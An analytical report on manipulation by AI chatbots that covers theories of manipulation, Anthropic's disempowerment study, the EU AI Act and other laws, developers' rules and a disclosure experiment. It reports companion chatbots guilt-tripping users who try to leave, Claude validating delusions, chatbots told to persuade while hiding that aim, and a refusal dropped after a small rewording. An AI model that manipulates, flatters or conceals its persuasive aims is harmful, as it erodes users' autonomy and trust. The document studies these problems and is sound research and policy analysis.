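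The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people wouldn't want a life free of all manipulation, because courtship would be impossible without some. One reply is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the aims they have chosen. The witness, for example, wants to help convict the right person, and a false memory of a gun makes him less able to do so.

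Manipulation can even protect an autonomous choice. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving guilt-trips her into staying away. He may be justified, but it would still have been better to find another way. If so, there must be something wrong with manipulation besides any harm it does to a person's overall autonomy.

### Four examples

The table applies these theories to four cases: a police chatbot praises an answer that accepted a false detail, a companion chatbot pleads with a user not to leave, an assistant offers a shopping list after giving a recipe, and a chatbot argues openly for a political position.

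| Example | Hidden influence | Trickery or pressure | Indifference to reasons | Would the user endorse the result? | Would the user accept how it came about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised false answer | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Yes | No |
| Plea not to leave | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Suggested next step | Not manipulation, unless it serves a hidden aim | Not manipulation | Depends on why the system offers it | Usually | Usually |
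| Open argument | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if it misleads | Depends on how the system chooses its arguments | Usually | Not if it relied on false claims |

The praised answer is also the clearest case of bypassing reason, because the person thinks about the security camera and never considers whether there was a car. It is a problem under every test except endorsement.

If manipulation means hidden influence, then a chatbot that openly pleads with a user not to leave is, oddly, not manipulating them, unless we count the company's commercial motive as hidden. The plea's effect on autonomy varies from user to user. One person stays because they enjoy being polite, and another stays out of guilt they would rather not feel.

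Offering a shopping list is harmless if the assistant does so because people who ask for recipes often need one. But if the developer trained it to offer whatever prolongs the conversation, Klenk would have to call the same offer manipulation, though perhaps a trivial kind.

The most surprising result of Klenk's definition is that even open argument can count as manipulation. Some of the chatbots in the political persuasion studies chose between draft replies by predicting which would change the user's opinion most. That method ignores whether a reply gives the user good reasons, so it is indifferent in Klenk's sense even when every sentence is true. It seems better to call the developer's method manipulative while accepting that a user who received true and relevant reasons may still have formed an autonomous opinion.

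### If every reply frames something

A chatbot can't completely avoid influencing people. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. A chatbot that describes the operation has to give one of these figures, or give both and put one first. Some defenders of nudges (small changes to how people encounter a choice, meant to improve their decisions) argue that deliberately choosing a frame can't be manipulative, because there has to be some frame.

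Noggle answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. Just before the door closes, he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the car. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him for doing this on purpose.

The story shows that inevitability alone is not an excuse. It doesn't show that choosing a frame is wrong, because Jones meant to harm his rival, whereas a doctor may mean to help her patient. But anyone who can choose the wording and knows it will affect a decision should have a good reason for the choice. For a chatbot, that responsibility falls mainly on the developer, whose choice may affect millions of conversations. Giving both survival and death rates is easier to justify than giving only the rate that favours surgery, because it shows the patient that both rates describe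 the same risk.

Ending a reply without a suggestion leaves users freer to set the direction, but people with a health question may not know what to ask next. Making a chatbot passive is also a design choice, so the developer remains responsible for its effects.

### Google DeepMind's distinction

Developers need a definition they can apply to a chatbot's output. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, proposes one. The paper calls an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Unlike Klenk's definition,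 this one can be applied without knowing the manipulator's attitude.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation harms people's autonomy or their ability to think for themselves, even if they end up better off. Rational persuasion doesn't do this, but it can still turn out badly. For example, someone may be persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The researchers focus on the process partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

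They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because people often mix the two kinds of persuasion. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body. El-Sayed and colleagues add that even good arguments aren't rational persuasion if they use technical language the listener can't understand. The definition leaves open whether understanding each claim is enough when there are too many for users to check, as in the contest with the debaters.

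In later tests of Gemini, Akbulut and colleagues measured process by counting manipulative tactics and outcome by recording changes in what people believed and did. The number of tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed. The researchers call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because people may have responded to good arguments as well as to manipulation. For the same reason, a change of opinion isn't by itself evidence of lost autonomy.

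### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

People can also lose some control over their beliefs and choices without anyone trying to manipulate them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out.

They consider someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. If a town were deciding whether to clear a forest for a development, a chatbot could disempower a resident by wrongly telling her that the land is scrub, pressuring her into ranking economic needs above the environment, or drafting a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. The witness with the false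 memory would also count as disempowered, however sincerely he endorsed it, because his belief is inaccurate.

People can rely on others without being disempowered. A patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting on her own values, and a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but still controls her life.

The researchers usually couldn't tell what a user's real values were, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds in each relevant conversation. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might let Claude make moral judgements or decisions across much of their life. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's post about the study. The last column covers conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false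 belief or taken an action that didn't fit their values.

| What was at risk | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 245 | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 113 | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that put users' beliefs at severe risk. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind (Anthropic's post gives about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

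These rates are approximate. The researchers checked the ratings against human ones, and over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who later regretted a decision but didn't say so in the same conversation.

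When beliefs were at risk, Claude most often validated what the user already thought, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED". With value judgements, it often judged people in the user's life, for example by calling a partner toxic. With actions, it most often wrote complete messages, which users seemed to send unchanged. Anthropic stresses that these users weren't "passively manipulated", since they asked questions like "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answers.

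That distinction matters for the theories of manipulation, which all concern what the influencer does. A user who asks for a verdict on her boyfriend and gets a confident one hasn't necessarily faced pressure or a hidden aim, but she may still end the relationship for reasons she would reject if she thought about them. Her asking for advice doesn't make the adviser blameless, especially if it has heard only one side.

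### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

When there were signs that disempowerment had happened, ratings fell below average if users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. (The latter occurred in this sample but not in the main one.) Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. Most of the users who seemed to have acted on such beliefs, for example by ending relationships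 or confronting supposed conspirators, still believed them afterwards.

Users can be satisfied with a conversation that gave them a false belief, because they don't know the belief is false. Someone who wrongly thinks that Claude has exposed a plot against them has good reason to be grateful, just as a witness might thank an interviewer for helping him remember a gun that was never there. The influence has changed the standard the user judges it by. Users also tend to rate a response before they see its consequences. They may like a drafted message when it appears and hate it after the reply arrives.

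Regret is more informative but also has weaknesses. It depends partly on luck, because a person whose AI-written message saved a relationship is unlikely to complain that it wasn't in their own words. People also regret choices that were entirely their own. And a low rating can come from a user whose autonomy the chatbot respected, such as one who wanted a verdict on a friend and was instead asked what they valued in the friendship.

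Developers who train models to win approval could unintentionally reward disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to draw out such replies. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and picked the one that scored highest with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting by its scores didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. The preference model therefore lacked the bias found in users' raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

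A better measure would follow Christman and ask people whether they accept how the chatbot influenced them, once they know what it was doing. Researchers studying the companion chatbot Day came close to this when they showed participants the goals behind their conversations. Some were comfortable with what they learned and others weren't, which we couldn't have known from their satisfaction beforehand. This test is still limited because researchers have to describe the influence, and people will probably respond differently to "it tried to keep you interested" than to "it tried to stop you leaving".

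## Laws, developers' rules and disclosure

Regulators can't ask every user whether they accept how a chatbot influenced them, so lawmakers and developers have to write rules in advance for conversations they will mostly never see. Many of these rules require a chatbot to identify itself as an AI. This requirement is easier to check than a ban on manipulation, but an experiment published in August 2026 suggests that disclosure does little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

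### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* are the most detailed official account of how to interpret the ban, though they don't bind the courts. They advise reading the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

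Suppose a user of a companion app says goodnight, and the companion replies that it exists only for them and needs them to stay. The user feels guilty and keeps chatting for another minute. The ban would apply only if this case met every part of the test.

The app must first have used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The plea isn't subliminal, because the user can read it, but it could well be purposefully manipulative. The Commission applies that term to techniques designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or psychological weakness. A technique can qualify even if the user is fully aware of its influence, as long as they can't control or resist it. The law therefore doesn't adopt the theory that manipulation has to be hidden, although the Commission says it usually is.

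The company needn't have intended the plea either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques and systems meant to change behaviour. Lawmakers then added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and unintended distortion of behaviour. The Commission's example is a system that learns to manipulate from its training data. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions. A company might use this defence for a single line from a user-written character. The defence would be less convincing for an app that gave manipulative replies to more than half of the goodbyes in an audit, as two companion apps did.

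The technique must also appreciably impair the user's ability to make an informed decision. This condition is harder to meet, since the user knows they can close the app and may know exactly why they feel guilty. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, and the average person who writes back politely hasn't obviously lost the ability to decide. A user who believes the companion will suffer has a better case, because they are basing their decision on something false.

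The impairment must then lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made. There is fairly good evidence for this: in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a guilt-laden reply kept people an average of 26 seconds longer than a friendly one. The Commission asks only for a plausible causal link, and a likely effect counts even if it hasn't happened yet. But the Commission also requires a substantial effect on behaviour, and an extra 26 seconds is a small one.

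The last condition is significant harm, which a single plea would almost certainly not cause. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is lasting. Brief, reversible effects may count if they happen often enough. A nightly plea that keeps a lonely person from sleeping or seeing friends is therefore more likely to qualify than a single plea that delays someone by a minute.

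The Commission says the ban could cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and so puts them at risk of suicide. It says the ban doesn't cover a companion app whose human-like design makes it more engaging but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Most real disputes will fall between these two examples.

Children have more protection under Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban still requires significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, so a lonely adult would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

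### After the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* of 8 July 2026 amended the AI Act. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged.

It did change who enforces the Act. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. That should cover ChatGPT and Claude. A small company that builds a companion app on another company's model will usually answer to a national authority instead.

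The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of bans yet, partly because nobody had experience enforcing them. Smith (2026) reports in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* that the Commission decided to monitor self-help therapy chatbots and collect more evidence.

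As of December 2026, there seems to be no published decision applying Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot. The AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) says this is because their AI agents hacked other firms.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Several American states, including New York, California and Connecticut, have passed laws that cover companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The table compares the New York, California and Chinese rules with the AI Act. Its last row describes the Chinese draft, which may differ from the final rules.

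| Rules | Must it say it is an AI? | Breaks | Emotional pressure | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless this is obvious | No rule | Banned only if it meets every condition of Article 5 | No rule |
| California | Yes, if a reasonable person could take it for a human, and always for users known to be minors | A reminder every three hours for users known to be minors | No specific rule | No rule |
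| New York | Yes, at the start and every three hours | No rule | No specific rule | No rule |
| China (draft) | Yes | A reminder after two hours of continuous use | Bans emotional manipulation and designing for dependence | Users must have an easy way out, and the service must stop when they ask |

The New York and California laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide. Neither law directly forbids a companion chatbot from pleading with a user who is leaving. Under New York's law, an app could remind a user that it isn't human and then say it will be lonely without them.

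The Chinese draft comes closest to addressing chatbots that plead with users to stay. Its ban on emotional manipulation has the same definition problem as the EU's, but an inspector could check its rule on leaving by saying goodbye to the chatbot and seeing how it responds.

The EU may go further for children. On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would cover companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that companies would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot also couldn't use what a child said in earlier conversations, except for safety.

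Legal action against companion apps has mostly concerned matters other than how chatbots shape what users say. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and a €5 million fine in Italy. Mills overstates their effect in saying that they have established legal liability for emotionally designed AI products, since a settlement isn't a court ruling and a complaint is only a request for an agency to act.

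The Italian fine was for breaches of data protection law. According to *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a Sciences Po law clinic with the European consumer organisation BEUC, Replika's owner lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. More cases may come from California, where SB 243 lets people sue over violations that injure them. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

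### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the versions from late 2025, a model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. It must not treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. It should also avoid flattery and support users' relationships with other people, even if the users see it as a companion.

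Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses similar issues and is used in training the model. Under the constitution, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude influences someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. This is close to Christman's test of whether people would accept how they came to want something.

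Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it wants people to return to Claude because Claude does them good, as a caring friend would, and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts that people will rely on Claude in ways they would endorse if they thought about it.

Neither company's rules require proof of significant harm, so they would prohibit a chatbot from trying to make users feel guilty for saying goodnight, which the AI Act probably allows. However, a company can change its rules at any time, and a user harmed by a breach may have no legal claim.

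Rules also have to cover aims that a campaign or shop gives a model through its instructions. The Model Spec's rule about agendas concerns the model's own. Anthropic lets businesses customise Claude but not use it against the people it is talking to, for example by having it create false urgency. People could still disagree about how this limit applies to a campaign that sincerely believes its policy is good for voters.

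A developer's written rules show how it wants its models to behave, but not whether they do. ChatGPT has pleaded with a user who treated it as a partner, which is hard to reconcile with the Model Spec, though the conversation may predate the current rules. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found that Claude confirmed some users' delusions, but the conversations took place in the month before Anthropic published the constitution. Neither example shows how well the current rules work.

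In a small, more recent test, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, who were preparing an experiment on disclosure, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to argue for 60 British policies without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. It refused only one, a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", and only in five of ten attempts. When they reworded the end of that policy to say that some people on lower incomes "may pay more tax", it complied every time. OpenAI may consider such campaigning legitimate, but a refusal that a small change in wording can remove gives users little protection.

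A better test would give the same goodbyes and hidden aims to a model before and after its developer changed the rules. People could then judge the replies without knowing which version wrote each one. The developer would have to repeat the test with every new model, because a rule that worked for one may not work for the next.

### "This is an AI" and "this AI is trying to persuade you"

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking with a chatbot. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the start of enforcement as a step towards AI that people "can understand and trust" (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive, in an experiment run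 the week before the rule took effect.

They recruited 1,500 adults in the UK and assigned each person one of the 60 policies. Participants rated the policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with GPT-5.6, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. They took the instructions and the policies from the earlier study of political persuasion by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and chose these policies because AI had already proved persuasive on them.

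The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, which differed only in what they saw on the screen. The first saw no notice. Before the chat, the second saw a card for at least ten seconds. It had the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk with an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated the point throughout the conversation.

The third group's card had the same badge and statement, followed by "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, said the chatbot had instructions not to admit what it was doing, and quoted those instructions. It also said that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. The banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot was there to change the user's opinion.

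| Notice | People | Average move towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| "This is an AI" | 494 | 13.1 points |
| "This is an AI", plus its aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

Disclosing that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as negligible, and the data ruled out anything larger. Also disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced the effect by 0.25 SD, or about half.

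The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In all three groups, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking with an AI. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. People hadn't missed the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it.

Labeling a chatbot as an AI also doesn't tell people the chatbot's purpose. The same label would fit a chatbot that helps with a tax return and one that campaigns for a flat tax. The longer notice told people which side the chatbot had been given and that it would hide this, which they could hardly have worked out from the label.

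People who saw the longer notice reported arguing back in their heads more than those who saw only the AI label, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative, by 0.62 points, and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. Their anger was 0.13 points higher, which could be chance, and average anger was below 2 out of 7 in every group.

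This fits Tomaino's finding that people who argue back change their minds less. It doesn't prove that arguing back caused the smaller effect, because participants gave their final opinions before they reported arguing back. Some may also have reported less change because the notice made them want to seem independent.

The experiment can't show which part of the longer notice mattered. People may have reacted more to learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim than to the aim itself. A campaign with nothing to hide might therefore lose less influence from a notice. All three groups also knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation, which already hinted at its purpose. A chatbot that seems to have no sponsor, like the one that slipped remarks about basic income into everyday conversations, could lose more influence from a notice, though nobody has tested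 this.

The notice reduced the conversation's overall influence, but the researchers didn't test whether it made people better at rejecting false claims. The smaller effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people made better decisions.

### Objections and replies

Companies and regulators may struggle to apply rules with vague terms such as "significant harm". BEUC's report argues that unclear definitions limit the use of Article 5 against companion apps, and that the harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. It recommends recognising emotional dependency without requiring physical harm. The Commission reads the ban as already covering psychological harm, so the main problem is proof. It is hard to show that an app caused someone's depression, especially if they were lonely before they downloaded it.

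A precise list of banned tactics would soon be out of date, so vague terms have an advantage, but regulators can combine a general ban with narrower rules. They can also use consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. A chatbot's plea not to cancel a paid subscription would be a good first case, since the user is making a decision about money.

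The KIDS Act proposal shows how hard it can be to regulate a relationship as a whole. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that dependency may develop over months of harmless-looking messages. The limit on memory could also prevent a chatbot from following up the next day when a child mentions suicidal thoughts. The safety exception covers that case, but companies then have to decide which memories are needed for safety. Particular behaviours that Roeingh mentions, such as a chatbot acting upset when a child leaves, would be easier to test for.

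People stop reading notices they see often. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants were paid to take part and saw their notice only once, for at least ten seconds. Someone who sees the same notice every morning will probably click past it. Notices about persuasion could be kept unusual by showing them only when a chatbot has been given a side to argue or a product to sell. They could also appear next to the recommendation they concern, much as the most promising privacy reminders appear just before a user sends a message.

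Companies can also write dishonest notices, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to carry their sponsor's name but don't apply to chatbots.

Disclosure would also hurt honest persuaders. People who saw the longer notice thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it. A health service that used a chatbot to explain vaccines might lose some of its influence, even if everything the chatbot said was true. That loss would matter, but the chatbot in the experiment still moved people by 6.3 points after disclosing its aim. A health service can also explain why it wants people to be vaccinated, whereas the experiment's notice didn't explain the campaign's reasons.

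Bans on pressure could also catch encouragement that people want. Someone may download a running app precisely for prompts like "You're stopping already?" The Commission's guidelines protect most such cases through the harm requirement. They even allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and their health improves. That exception goes too far if, as El-Sayed and colleagues argue, manipulation is wrong partly because of how it works and not only because of its results.

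Consent is a better way to separate encouragement from manipulation. In another of the Commission's examples, a language app uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster, tells them so, and lets them decide whether to use it. A runner could similarly ask an app to nag them and turn the nagging off later. A rule could allow such uses and still forbid companion apps from making users feel guilty for saying goodnight.

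Such a rule would need an exception for emergencies. If a user's goodbye suggests that they are about to kill themselves, the chatbot should urge them to contact someone who can help, even if they have said that they want to leave.
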